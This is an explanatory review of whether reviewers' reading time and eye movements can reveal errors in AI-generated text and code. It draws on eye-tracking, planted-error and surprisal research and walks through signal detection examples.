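# Can reading time and gaze reveal errors in AI-generated text?

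## What reading time and gaze measure, and what revealing an error would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write text and code that a person, the overseer, then has to accept or reject. Overseers check much of this output mainly by reading it. Psychologists have studied eye movements for more than a century, and some researchers now ask whether an overseer's recorded pauses, second looks or long stays on a sentence can show that the sentence is wrong, even when the overseer goes on to approve it.

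The question matters in practice because AI increases the amount of work people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. The developers submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changed code that a colleague should review before they enter the product. By April 2026, each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so the reduced review had not caused an obvious large increase in bad code, although that measure misses many kinds of defect.

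An overseer in that position has to choose where to read closely, and the usual cues are weak. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that good prose no longer separates good work from bad in academic peer review, because anyone can now have competent prose on demand. The overseer's own confidence is a poor guide too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the automatic checks did not expose. In 43 tasks, the programmer failed to fix such a fault and rated their confidence in the result. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those tasks, so asking them how sure they felt would have exposed few of the failures. The weakness of these cues makes it appealing to use a process signal, which is a recording of how someone reads or works rather than the judgement they give at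 the end.

### How researchers record reading

When people read, their eyes move in jumps, called saccades, separated by rests, called fixations. Readers take in the text during fixations, which typically last 200 to 250 milliseconds (ms), according to van der Sluis and van den Broek (2022) in *Feedback beyond accuracy*. Saccades take 20 to 40 ms. In skilled readers, about one in ten is a regression, a movement back to text the eye has already passed. Researchers use an algorithm to identify fixations in the gaze record. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that changing the algorithm's settings can alter both the number and the length of the fixations.

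Suppose someone reads "The bridge opened in 1932". The eye lands on "1932" for 220 ms, shifts slightly within it for another 180, jumps back to "opened" for 250, returns to "1932" for 300 and then moves on. First-pass reading time is the time spent on "1932" before the eye first leaves it, here 400 ms. Total reading time includes the return visit and comes to 700 ms. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026) also reports go-past time, which runs from the first landing on a word until the eye moves past it to the right. Here it is 950 ms because it includes the 250 ms spent back on "opened". An error that the reader notices late could lengthen total and go-past time without changing first-pass time.

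Reading times are slightly harder to compare across studies because studies treat skipped words differently. *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated texts, gives a skipped word a first-pass time of zero, whereas the analysis in *Segmented relations between online reading behaviors, text properties, and reader–text interactions* excludes it. If half the readers skip a word and the other half spend 240 ms on it, its average is 120 ms under the first rule and 240 ms under the second.

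To measure gaze on anything larger than a word, researchers usually draw a boundary around a region of the screen, such as a paragraph or a panel of code, and add up the time the gaze stays inside it. This total is called gaze dwell time. Hooge and colleagues list looking time, total fixation time and glance duration as other labels for it, with varying definitions. In interface logs, "dwell time" instead means how long a passage stays on screen. Unlike gaze dwell time, this keeps increasing when a reader leaves the window open and walks away.

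The equipment determines how precisely a recording can locate a reaction. Laboratory trackers light the eye with infrared and film it, often with the reader's head on a support. Staub and colleagues sampled gaze 1,000 times a second and showed each sentence on a single line. A good laboratory tracker errs by about half a degree of visual angle, which Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, convert into 1.4 letters for fairly large type at 60 cm, so the estimate usually falls on the right word. Trackers that sit below an ordinary screen leave the head free but constrain the layout. Beelders (2025), in *Guiding the Gaze*, used one and widened the line spacing to keep the gaze estimates accurate.

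Smart glasses even let the wearer move about. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025) call this type of set-up head-free in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their programmers with such glasses and analysed gaze over whole tasks, using measures such as fixations per minute.

For now, a webcam can show which paragraph someone is reading more reliably than which word, because its main weakness is locating the gaze. WebGazer, a free program that estimates gaze in the browser, has an average error of 4.17 degrees, or more than 12 letters, enough to place the gaze on the wrong word most of the time. A more recent method that analyses stored video reduces the error to about 2.4 degrees. Thirty frames a second is also too slow to capture saccades fully, but Serrano-Carot and colleagues cite a simulation in which laboratory data, thinned to about that rate,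 still showed longer fixations on rare words.

Self-paced reading and interface logging need no camera. In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to bring up each new word or segment, and the experimenter measures the time between presses. The earlier text usually disappears, so the method can't record returns to earlier text. Interface logs record scrolling, clicks, keystrokes and completion times. They fit most easily into ordinary work, and search systems already use click and browsing records to infer what users find relevant, but their measurements apply to a passage at best, and often only to the whole task.

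### Why readers slow down

Treating a long fixation as a sign of trouble requires some version of the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter formulated in 1980. It holds that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. This link is well established for word recognition but much less so for comprehension. Staub and colleagues contrast the assumption with E-Z Reader 10, a computational model in which recognising a word governs when the eyes move on, while fitting that word into the sentence happens in the background and affects eye movements only when it fails. Van der Sluis and van den Broek likewise conclude from earlier research that comprehension shows up in eye movements mainly when something in the text does not make sense.

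An error can slow reading, but only if it doesn't make sense to that reader at that moment. A reader may read a false sentence at normal speed if it fits what they already believe.

Slow reading is also an unreliable sign of error, because most of it has other causes. Rare words are the standard example. For ordinary horizontal text, *How does vertical reading affect saccade programming and lexical processing* reports an average total reading time of 374 ms on rare words and 321 ms on common ones. The times behind those averages had standard deviations of around 200 ms, several times the difference, so an effect that is clear in an average is very weak evidence about one reader on one word. Readers also often skip short words and look twice at long ones. They take longer on less predictable words, and researchers express predictability as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability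 in its context. Hard syntax makes readers look back, as in "While the nurse washed the baby slept", where they first take the baby to be the one being washed.

The effect of interest on gaze is harder to separate out. Van der Sluis and van den Broek had 30 people read 18 newspaper articles and rate how comprehensible and interesting each one was. Models built on the eye recordings explained about half of the variance in the comprehensibility ratings and about 30% of the variance in the interest ratings, so an unusual gaze pattern may reflect a difficult text or an appealing one. They also cite earlier work in which readers spent longer on interesting sentences but read interesting texts faster.

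Inattention may also affect reading time and gaze. According to the meta-analysis *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, readers' minds wander during about 20–40% of reading time. Hooge and colleagues describe one study in which fixations grew longer during mind wandering and another in which they did not. The second study identified lapses in attention by whether readers overlooked planted errors. Fatigue presumably has an effect too over a long session, and blurred or low-contrast text also slows reading. Experimenters can control for much of this by showing the same passage with and without an error and by comparing each reader with their own usual pace. An overseer at work can't make the first comparison because they have only one version of the text.

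### Kinds of error

Readers need different information to notice different kinds of error. A text can contradict itself, for instance by stating that a bridge opened in 1932 and, two paragraphs later, that it marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1975. A reader who remembers the first date can notice this. A text can also conflict with its source, as when a translation drops a "not" or a summary changes a figure. Someone who reads only the output may be unable to detect such an error. Finally, a text can conflict with the facts, which a reader can notice only by already knowing the truth or looking it up. The last two kinds are both called hallucinations, meaning statements by a model that its source or the facts do not support.

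Program code can also contain silent defects, which are errors that the available checks do not expose. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the faulty code passed every check the programmers could run from the interface. They could find the fault only by inspecting the code, reasoning about the requirements or writing their own test.

Gaze can respond to an error only if the reader has some way to register it. Evidence that gaze reveals contradictions within a story therefore does not show that it reveals hallucinated citations, and each kind of error needs its own evidence.

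### Three questions that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical test, an editor checks 40 short paragraphs that a model has written about a company's accounts. Twenty contain a wrong figure, and the rest are correct. She marks the ones she thinks are wrong while an eye tracker records how long she looks at each one (her dwell time).

| | She marks an error | She lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed paragraphs (20) | 8, at 30 seconds each | 12, at 20 seconds each |
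| Sound paragraphs (20) | 2, at 30 seconds each | 18, at 20 seconds each |

The overseer spends an average of 24 seconds on flawed paragraphs and 21 on sound ones. She also spends longer on the errors she catches than on those she misses, 30 seconds against 20. But the recording adds nothing to what she would say if asked, because every long reading is of a paragraph she marked herself, and the twelve flawed paragraphs she missed are indistinguishable in the recording from the eighteen sound ones she correctly passed. A study that reported only one of these differences in reading time would sound encouraging, even though the overseer had gained nothing.

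The recording would have been useful if the editor had spent 24 seconds on each flawed paragraph she missed, because her gaze would then have carried information that her verdict lacked. Even then, a fair test would compare her gaze with everything she could tell us, including how confident she was about each paragraph. Asking for a confidence rating is much cheaper than using an eye tracker.

A difference in reading time between caught and missed errors can also have more than one explanation. The editor may have slowed down because she noticed something, or noticed something because she was already reading slowly. Differences between people can produce the same pattern. Staub and colleagues found that readers who were slower on ordinary sentences also caught somewhat more grammatical errors (a correlation of .32), so slow readers will account for a disproportionate share of the caught errors.

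Her verdicts can be scored with four terms. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that she marks, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that she marks, 2 of 20, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since marking everything would give a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity is how well she tells flawed from sound items, and response bias is how readily she says "error" at all. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such decisions, separates the two by assuming that each item leaves some impression of wrongness and that the reader says "error" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. If the impressions from flawed and from sound items follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

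d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Response bias is then c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a positive value means reluctance to say "error". The editor has a d′ of about 1.03 and a c of about 0.77. A colleague who marks 14 of the flawed paragraphs and 6 of the sound ones has a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of zero. He catches nearly twice as many errors, yet he is hardly any better at telling right from wrong. He is just quicker to object.

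This kind of bias shifts easily. In the first experiment by Staub and colleagues, readers rejected 21.7% of sentences with a subtle agreement error and 8.5% of the correct versions. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed in some obvious agreement errors, expecting these to make readers less inclined to assume that a sentence was correct. Rejections of the same subtle errors rose to 35.5%.

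The same scores apply to a process signal once someone turns it into a rule. A rule that flags every paragraph on which the editor spends more than 25 seconds has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same as her own. Whether an overseer could accept such a rule would depend on how common errors are.

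## Readers of passages with planted errors

Psychologists were planting errors in texts long before chatbots existed, mostly to learn how people understand what they read. The experimenter knows where each error is and has a sound version of the same passage, so they can compare how people read the two versions, which an overseer at work can't do. Some of these experiments also record whether each reader noticed each error. Researchers can then check whether an error the reader missed still affected how they read, since that is when reading time or gaze would give an overseer new information.

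### Contradictions within a story

In the inconsistency paradigm, people read short stories in which an early sentence establishes a fact and a later target sentence contradicts it. Several sentences of other material separate the two, so that the reader stops actively thinking about the fact. Other readers see a version in which the early sentence agrees with the target. The target sentence is identical in both versions, so its wording can't explain a difference in reading time.

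Edward O'Brien and Jason Albrecht developed the method in the early 1990s. In one of their stories from 1992, a woman who is already standing outside a health club decides to go outside. In a better-known story from 1993, Mary meets a friend at a restaurant. One version describes her as a strict vegetarian and another as a lover of junk food. Some lines later, she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Participants pressed a key to bring up each new line, and they took longer to read the line with her order when she was a vegetarian. Rayner, Chace and colleagues, in *Eye Movements as Reflections of Comprehension Processes in Reading*, later confirmed with an eye tracker that readers fixate longer on the region containing an inconsistency.

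*Individual differences in updating information during reading* (Steiner, 2011), a thesis that O'Brien supervised, sets out two main explanations for the slowdown. On the explanation-based view, readers deliberately search their memory to keep the story coherent and slow down when they find a conflict. On the memory-based view, the words of the new sentence automatically reactivate related material from earlier in the story, so "cheeseburger" would bring back Mary's vegetarianism whether or not the reader was looking for problems.

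The difference matters here because an automatic process could slow a reader who never becomes aware of a contradiction. The classic experiments can't show whether this happens, because they averaged reading times over both the contradictions that readers noticed and those they didn't. The readers who noticed could account for the entire slowdown.

Automatic reactivation could also produce false alarms. Steiner gave people stories in which an early fact later stopped being true, and the text explained why. Skilled readers used the explanation to update their understanding. Less-skilled readers were still disrupted by the outdated fact, even though the story no longer contained a contradiction. If an overseer reacted this way to a report that mentioned an old figure and then corrected it, a rule based on reading time would flag the correction.

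Readers react less to contradictions when experimenters give them a second task that takes up working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. An overseer with a lot to keep track of might therefore read past an error that would otherwise have slowed them down.

### False statements that people overlook

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Erickson and Mattson warned participants in the original 1981 experiments that some questions might be distorted, but participants still gave the usual wrong answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. When the experimenters turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, people still accepted 26.5% of them as true.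 An overseer who checks a chatbot's answer is in a similar position, because they have been warned that it may contain errors and sometimes know enough to spot them.

The illusion depends on how well the wrong word fits. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, so the question sounds right. Daneman, Lennertz and Hannon (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, used sentences such as one in which Amanda was bouncing all over because she had taken too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often failed to report a problem, even though sedatives would have had the opposite effect. Less-skilled readers had particular difficulty with "tranquillizing stimulants", a self-contradictory phrase in which "stimulants" fits the story.

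How badly a word fits its context also affects how soon an error shows up in eye movements. *The Effect of Plausibility* (Rayner, Warren and colleagues, 2004) compared odd sentences, in which someone chops carrots with an axe, to senseless ones, in which someone inflates carrots with a pump. The senseless sentences disrupted reading as soon as the eye reached the carrots, while the odd ones did so considerably later. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* examined words that refer back to something earlier in a text but name the wrong thing. The time readers spent on such a word depended on how much its meaning overlapped with that of the right word, not on whether it was correct.

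To learn whether missed errors affect reading, an experimenter must ask readers about each passage and sort the recordings by their answers. Bohan and Sanford (2008) did this in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, and Bohan's doctoral thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007), gives the details. Twenty-eight students read 22 very short stories, half of which contained an anomaly. In one story, hijackers forced a jumbo jet to land in Canada, and the authorities "negotiated" with the scared and desperate hostages. The word "hostages" is wrong because authorities negotiate with hijackers. The sound version replaces "negotiated" with "communicated", which makes "hostages" correct.

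The students answered a comprehension question after each story and knocked on the table if they had noticed an anomaly. They caught 49.7% of the anomalies, even though a quiz at the end confirmed that they had the necessary knowledge.

The students' total reading time on the critical word averaged 718 ms when they caught an anomaly, 443 ms when they missed it, and 558 ms on the same word in sound stories. The difference between missed anomalies and sound words was not statistically reliable, but there was no sign that the missed errors drew extra attention. If anything, a rule that flagged long reading times would have rated the missed errors as less suspicious than sound text. First-pass times were similar in all three cases, so most of the extra time on caught anomalies came from rereading. Readers looked back from the few words after the critical word in 42% of the stories where they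 caught the anomaly, 27% of those where they missed it, and 21% of the sound ones. The difference between 27% and 21% was not statistically reliable either.

Bohan argues that the experiment was sensitive enough to have detected an effect of the missed anomalies. He estimates that its clearest measures, which concern looking back, had at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of caught anomalies. But an error that readers overlook might well have a much smaller effect than one that makes them stop and reread. In total reading time, the comparison between missed anomalies and sound words had a standard error of 63 ms across readers, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 50 ms, or even 100 ms.

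Other experiments did find that undetected errors affected eye movements. *Your Very Helpful Brain in Action*, from Lund University, reports two eye-tracking experiments with antonyms that didn't fit their context, such as "high" where the text called for "low". In the first, readers returned significantly more often to wrong words that they had failed to detect. In the second, dwell times were longer on undetected errors. Unexpectedly, first fixations on detected errors were shorter than those on the correct words. Researchers who had people judge statements as true or false have also found delayed difficulty with anomalies that the readers missed. Bohan reports some signs of unconscious processing in the eye movements and brain responses from his other experiments, but he calls the effects weak and in need of replication.

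This is the most encouraging evidence so far for a useful process signal, but it is inconsistent. The reported traces tend to come late, in return visits and delayed effects, and readers make return visits for many other reasons. It is also unclear why the traces appear in some experiments and not in others, though the task may be one reason. Someone who has to judge whether a statement is true may reread it more than someone who reads a story and knocks if something seems wrong, and an overseer's work is arguably closer to judging statements.

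Asking readers how sure they are may also reveal some doubts that don't show in their answers, without an eye tracker. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that people's sensitivity to the error shows in lower confidence, even when they have little opportunity to deliberate. Confidence was a poor guide for the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who usually felt sure of code that contained a fault. But the Moses illusion involves a fact the reader knows and a word close to the right one, so the reader has more reason to doubt than a programmer who has never thought about the fault.

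### Grammatical errors

Readers overlook many grammatical errors, even though these should be easier to catch than false statements, since a fluent reader knows the grammar and the sentence contains all the evidence. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, asked 211 Danish high school students to underline every error they noticed while reading for comprehension. In most conditions, the students were less likely to notice the kinds of grammatical error that people their age often make. This may be because familiar errors are less surprising, but common errors also tend to sound like the correct form, which may make them harder to notice. Students who did well on a grammar quiz found more errors, as did those who said that language errors annoyed them.

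Most eye-tracking studies of grammatical errors find that readers look back from the error, and most also find longer reading times. But Søby and colleagues point out that only one of the studies they reviewed checked whether readers had perceived the sentences as wrong. That study, *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* (Huang and Staub, 2021), used sentences with two words in the wrong order, such as "The boy on sat the school bus".

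In their first experiment, 50 students judged as quickly as possible whether each sentence was well formed. They accepted 13.3% of the sentences with transposed words and rejected 6.7% of the grammatical ones. The second experiment came closer to ordinary reading. Its 63 participants read 180 sentences, answering a comprehension question after two-thirds of them and saying after the others whether anything had been wrong with the sentence. Each question appeared only after the sentence had disappeared, so readers didn't know while reading which kind to expect. They missed 14.4% of the transpositions.

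The table compares the second experiment with Bohan's experiment on anomalies such as the hostages example. The figures for transpositions are averages, estimated by a statistical model, for the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical.

| | Caught error | Missed error | Sound text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, first-pass time | 343 ms | 314 ms | 328 ms |
| False statement, total reading time | 718 ms | 443 ms | 558 ms |
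| Transposed words, first-pass time | 282 ms | 242 ms | 238 ms |
| Transposed words, total reading time | 517 ms | 373 ms | 356 ms |

Readers spent about 144 ms longer on a transposition when they caught it than when they missed it. When they missed it, every reading measure at that word was close to its value in correct sentences. They answered the question about 800 ms faster after a transposition they had caught, which suggests that they already knew the answer, and took about as long after a missed transposition as after a correct sentence.

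There were a few exceptions on the word before. In the first experiment, for example, readers spent about 41 ms more in total on that word when they missed the transposition than when the sentence was correct. Huang and Staub suspect that the unnatural speeded task was responsible, and they acknowledge that readers missed few transpositions. When they reanalysed the data on the assumption that a missed error does disrupt reading, they found a disruption, so the data were too thin to settle the question. They are more confident that caught and missed errors differ. The difference was already present in the first fixation on the word, so it is unlikely that readers registered every transposition and then mentally corrected the ones they didn't report.

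Researchers have since found similar results for other errors. Huang and Staub reanalysed an earlier experiment in which sentences contained "the" twice in a row. The second "the" disrupted reading immediately when readers noticed the repetition, but they found no evidence of disruption when readers missed it. Their 2021 review, *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, concludes that eye movements generally give no indication that the reader has registered a missed error. Staub, McMurray and Wickett's *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for errors involving short grammatical words such as "the". Much of this evidence comes from a single laboratory, although Bohan's work in Glasgow is consistent with it.

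The agreement errors in experiments by Staub and colleagues are a harder test, because readers accepted most of the faulty sentences. A typical one began "The editor of the magazines are reviewing". The error clearly disrupted reading when the reader went on to reject the sentence. When the reader accepted it, the effect was very small, and the researchers could explain it by the verb's surprisal. Such a small effect would not help an overseer much, because it doesn't distinguish an error from an unusual word.

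For grammatical errors, gaze data mostly duplicate what readers could report if asked immediately. The data might still be useful when readers give their verdict later. These experimenters asked about each sentence as soon as it disappeared, whereas an overseer may read several pages before giving a verdict, and could notice something odd on the first page but forget or dismiss it by the last. A gaze recording might recover that doubt, but an experiment would have to test this by delaying the question.

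Gaze can also show where a reader did not look. In the second transposition experiment, readers missed 17% of the transpositions when their eyes skipped at least one of the two words on the first pass, and 11% when they looked at both. With the repeated "the", they noticed 46% of the repetitions overall and 66% of those where they had looked at both words. Readers can therefore look directly at an error and still miss it. A record of skipped text doesn't indicate whether the text is wrong, but it could show an overseer which parts they have barely checked.

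### AI-generated passages and extra time

In the University of Central Florida dissertation *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) applied the inconsistency paradigm to AI-generated text. The passages were expository, explaining a subject instead of telling a story. Some readers had to find internal inconsistencies, where a passage contradicts itself, and others had to find external ones, where it conflicts with what people know about the world. Flores Cruz scored their answers for hits, sensitivity and response bias.

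The first experiment tested whether people read more critically when they believe an AI wrote the text. Flores Cruz attributed the passages to a human for some readers and to an AI for others, and named no author for the rest. The attribution had no significant effect on hit rate, sensitivity or response bias. Telling overseers that a text comes from an AI may therefore do little to help them find its errors, at least without advice about what to look for.

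Differences between readers seemed to matter more. In exploratory analyses, reading comprehension and working memory both predicted error detection. This makes sense for internal inconsistencies, since a reader can only notice a contradiction if they understood the earlier statement and remember it. Prior knowledge presumably matters more for external inconsistencies. These findings still need confirmation, but they fit Steiner's evidence that less-skilled readers react differently to conflicts in a text. A single reading-time threshold would probably work better for some overseers than for others.

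The second experiment presented text at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute, or one new word every 600, 200 or 100 ms. At the fastest setting, each word had less than half the time of a typical fixation. Flores Cruz was testing two competing predictions. Research on attitudes to technology suggests that people prefer faster systems, while research on reading suggests that high speed harms comprehension. Speed had no effect on attitudes to AI, but readers at 100 words per minute had a significantly higher hit rate than those at 600. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved the detection of inconsistencies.

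That conclusion is correct if detection means the number of errors caught. But the slowest group also had a more liberal response bias, meaning they were readier to say "error", and presentation speed did not affect sensitivity, which measures how well readers tell flawed passages from sound ones. The results suggest that the slowest group objected more often to flawed and sound passages alike, rather than getting better at telling them apart.

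In a hypothetical example, both groups have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, but the slow group catches 60% of the errors and the fast group 40%. The formula for d′ then gives false-alarm rates of about 23% and 11%. Out of 100 passages, of which 10 contain an error, the slow group would catch 6 errors and wrongly object to about 20 sound passages. The fast group would catch 4 and wrongly object to about 9. Catching two more errors could justify eleven more false alarms in a medical leaflet but not in routine emails. In either case, an overseer could have achieved the same result without slowing down, by deciding to object more readily.

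Readers who see a new word every 100 ms may be less willing to object because they blame any oddity on their own hurried reading. Huang and Staub found that fast readers missed more transpositions, and they similarly suggest that these readers may be aware at some level that their perception is unreliable. Readers with more time can't blame haste, and they also have more opportunity to find fault with a sound passage.

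The experiment could have missed a small improvement in sensitivity, because an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Flores Cruz also set the pace, whereas a process signal would rely on the pace readers choose, which might carry information that an imposed pace does not. But the experiment suggests that people who take longer over a passage may catch more errors partly because they have become more willing to object. Their reading times would then be weak evidence of which passages are wrong.

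## Why a fluent error may not slow the reader

Experimenters often plant errors by choosing a word that clashes with the rest of the story, such as "cheeseburger" for a vegetarian's meal. A language model, by contrast, gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one, usually one of the most likely, so its false words tend to be likely continuations. People also read likely words fastest. Readers may therefore read many of a model's errors at normal speed, unless something other than an unlikely word makes them notice.

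### How much an unexpected word slows reading

Researchers usually calculate surprisal, the measure of how unexpected a word is, as

S = −log2 p(word | context)

where p(word | context) is the word's probability given the text before it. The unit is the bit. A certain word has a surprisal of 0 bits and a word with a probability of one half has 1 bit. Each further halving adds another bit, so a one-in-a-million word has about 20. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, and researchers usually estimate them with a language model.

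*The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (Smith and Levy, 2013) compared surprisal with the eye movements of 10 people who each read about 50,000 words of newspaper text, and with the key presses of students who read word by word. In both datasets, reading time rose linearly with surprisal, from near-certain words to one-in-a-million words. A drop in probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 therefore slows a reader about as much as a drop from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

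Smith and Levy suggest that this happens because people process a word in many small pieces. The probabilities of the pieces multiply to give the word's probability, while the times spent on them add up. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the total reading time would depend on the logarithm of the word's probability.

Later work mostly supports a linear relationship between reading time and surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found it in languages from five families. Shain, Meister and colleagues, in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, found it in six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. Brothers and Kuperberg had reported in 2021 that reading time follows probability itself rather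 than its logarithm. But Buggy and colleagues repeated their experiment with eye tracking in 2026 and found a logarithmic relationship, according to *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

Reading time rises only slightly with surprisal. In Smith and Levy's graphs, a one-in-a-million word slows the reader by at most 80 ms compared with a perfectly predictable one, or 4 ms per bit, even counting the delay on the words that follow. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12.4 ms per bit in one of its calculations. This is an optimistic upper value for a measure that includes rereading, so it can serve as a ceiling. Both slopes are averages over many readings, and in the GREAT eye-tracking data, covered in the next section, surprisal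 correlates only weakly with fixations.

The delay also spreads beyond the word that causes it. In Smith and Levy's eye-tracking data, it began on the unexpected word and continued on the next one. In their key-press data, it began only on the next word and lasted for two more. A tool that flagged slow words would often mark words just after the one that caused the delay.

### A false date that is nearly as likely as the true one

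Suppose a model has written "The bridge opened in" and gives the true year, 1932, a probability of 0.4 and a false year, 1934, a probability of 0.3. The surprisal of 1932 is 1.32 bits and that of 1934 is 1.74, a difference of about 0.415. At 4 ms per bit, the false year would take

0.415 × 4 ≈ 1.7 ms

longer to read. Even at 12.4 ms per bit, the difference is only about 5 ms, or 2 to 3% of a typical fixation.

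This conclusion doesn't depend much on whether reading time varies with the logarithm of a word's probability. If Brothers and Kuperberg were right and the full 80 ms were spread evenly over the range of probabilities, a word whose probability was 0.1 lower would take 8 ms longer to read.

Researchers would struggle to detect such a small effect even in a laboratory, and an overseer may read the sentence only once. If reading times have a standard deviation of around 200 ms, as they did in the experiment on rare and common words, researchers would need more than 20,000 readings of each of the two years for an 80% chance of detecting a 5 ms difference.

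The less likely an error is, the more it would slow the reader. The table compares false years of different probabilities with a true year whose probability is 0.4.

| Probability of the false year | Extra surprisal | Extra time at 4 ms per bit | Extra time at 12.4 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 bits | 2 ms | 5 ms |
| 0.1 | 2.0 bits | 8 ms | 25 ms |
| 0.01 | 5.3 bits | 21 ms | 66 ms |
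| 0.001 | 8.6 bits | 35 ms | 107 ms |

But the errors at the bottom of the table hardly ever happen. A model that picks words in proportion to their probabilities would write the year in the first row 300 times as often as the year in the last. Many systems also favour the most likely words, which makes unlikely errors even rarer. If the model wrongly gives 1934 a higher probability than the correct year, 1932, surprisal predicts that people will read the error slightly faster than the truth.

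Readers may slow down a little at any year, true or false. Wilcox and colleagues found that in most of the languages they studied, reading time also depends on contextual entropy, the average surprisal of the words that could come next. Entropy is high where many continuations are plausible, as they often are before a date or a name. But it depends only on the preceding words, so it is the same whether the model then writes the right year or a wrong one. At best, this slowdown would show where the model could easily have gone wrong, which the model's own probabilities already show without a reader.

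### When the reader's expectations differ from the model's

The calculation assumes that the reader's expectations resemble the model's, which is clearly false for a reader who knows when the bridge opened. Such a reader might give 1932 a probability of 0.95 and 1934 a probability of 0.001, a difference of 9.9 bits. At 4 ms per bit, the false year would take about 40 ms longer to read. The reader would probably also notice the error and go back to it, which can take much longer, as it did when Bohan's readers caught an anomaly.

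At the other extreme, a reader who knows nothing about the bridge might find 1932 and 1934 equally likely. Surprisal then predicts no difference in reading time, whatever probabilities the model assigned. Someone who wrongly believes the bridge opened in 1934 would slow down at the correct date.

Larger language models can match readers' expectations less well than smaller ones. Shain and colleagues found that the probabilities from GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, fitted reading times better than those from GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the test passages during training, which would make it too good at predicting them. Timkey and colleagues also found that larger models were worse at predicting how people read difficult sentences.

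A large model's training data contains far more names and dates than any one person knows, so the model may assign a high probability to a word that would surprise most readers. This makes the example's calculation less reliable, but it doesn't help an overseer who doesn't know the fact. If a better model gave 1932 a probability of 0.99 and still occasionally wrote 1934, the overseer would have no more reason to pause at 1934 than before.

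An error should be very surprising when it contradicts earlier text, for example if the model writes that the bridge opened in 1934 a few paragraphs after giving the year as 1932. But *Towards A Scanpath-Conditioned Surprisal Theory* (2026) reports that surprisal fits reading times better when researchers calculate it from what the reader has looked at and probably remembers, rather than from everything on the page. An overseer who skimmed the first date may therefore not find the second one odd.

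### What makes readers look back

Timkey and colleagues tested whether surprisal explains everything about how people read. They recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult but correct sentences, such as "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial". Readers at first think the suspect showed someone the file, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "deserves". The control version has "that" after "showed", which prevents the misreading.

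The researchers then calculated the surprisal of every word in 409 ways, using language models of many sizes and designs. They estimated how surprisal relates to reading time in 40 ordinary sentences from news and fiction, and used that relationship to predict how much the ambiguity would disrupt reading. If surprisal fully explained the disruption, the predictions should have matched the disruption observed in readers.

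The table gives averages over three types of ambiguous sentence. The critical word is the one that resolves the ambiguity, like "deserves" in the example.

| Effect of the ambiguity | Measured | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the critical word, when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back from the critical word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in looking back from the next word | 102% | 21% |
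| Extra time before moving past the next word, when the reader looked back from it | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted reading time well while readers' eyes moved forward. Its prediction falls well within the uncertainty range around the 17 ms estimate, which is 6 to 27 ms. But surprisal predicted little of the looking back and almost none of the time readers spent on it.

Assuming that each bit of surprisal adds more reading time would not close the gap. Timkey and colleagues compared words in ambiguous sentences with words of the same surprisal in ordinary sentences. When readers looked back just after a word with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, they took an average of 802 ms to move on in the ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in the ambiguous ones. A formula that predicts reading time from surprisal alone would give the same time for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

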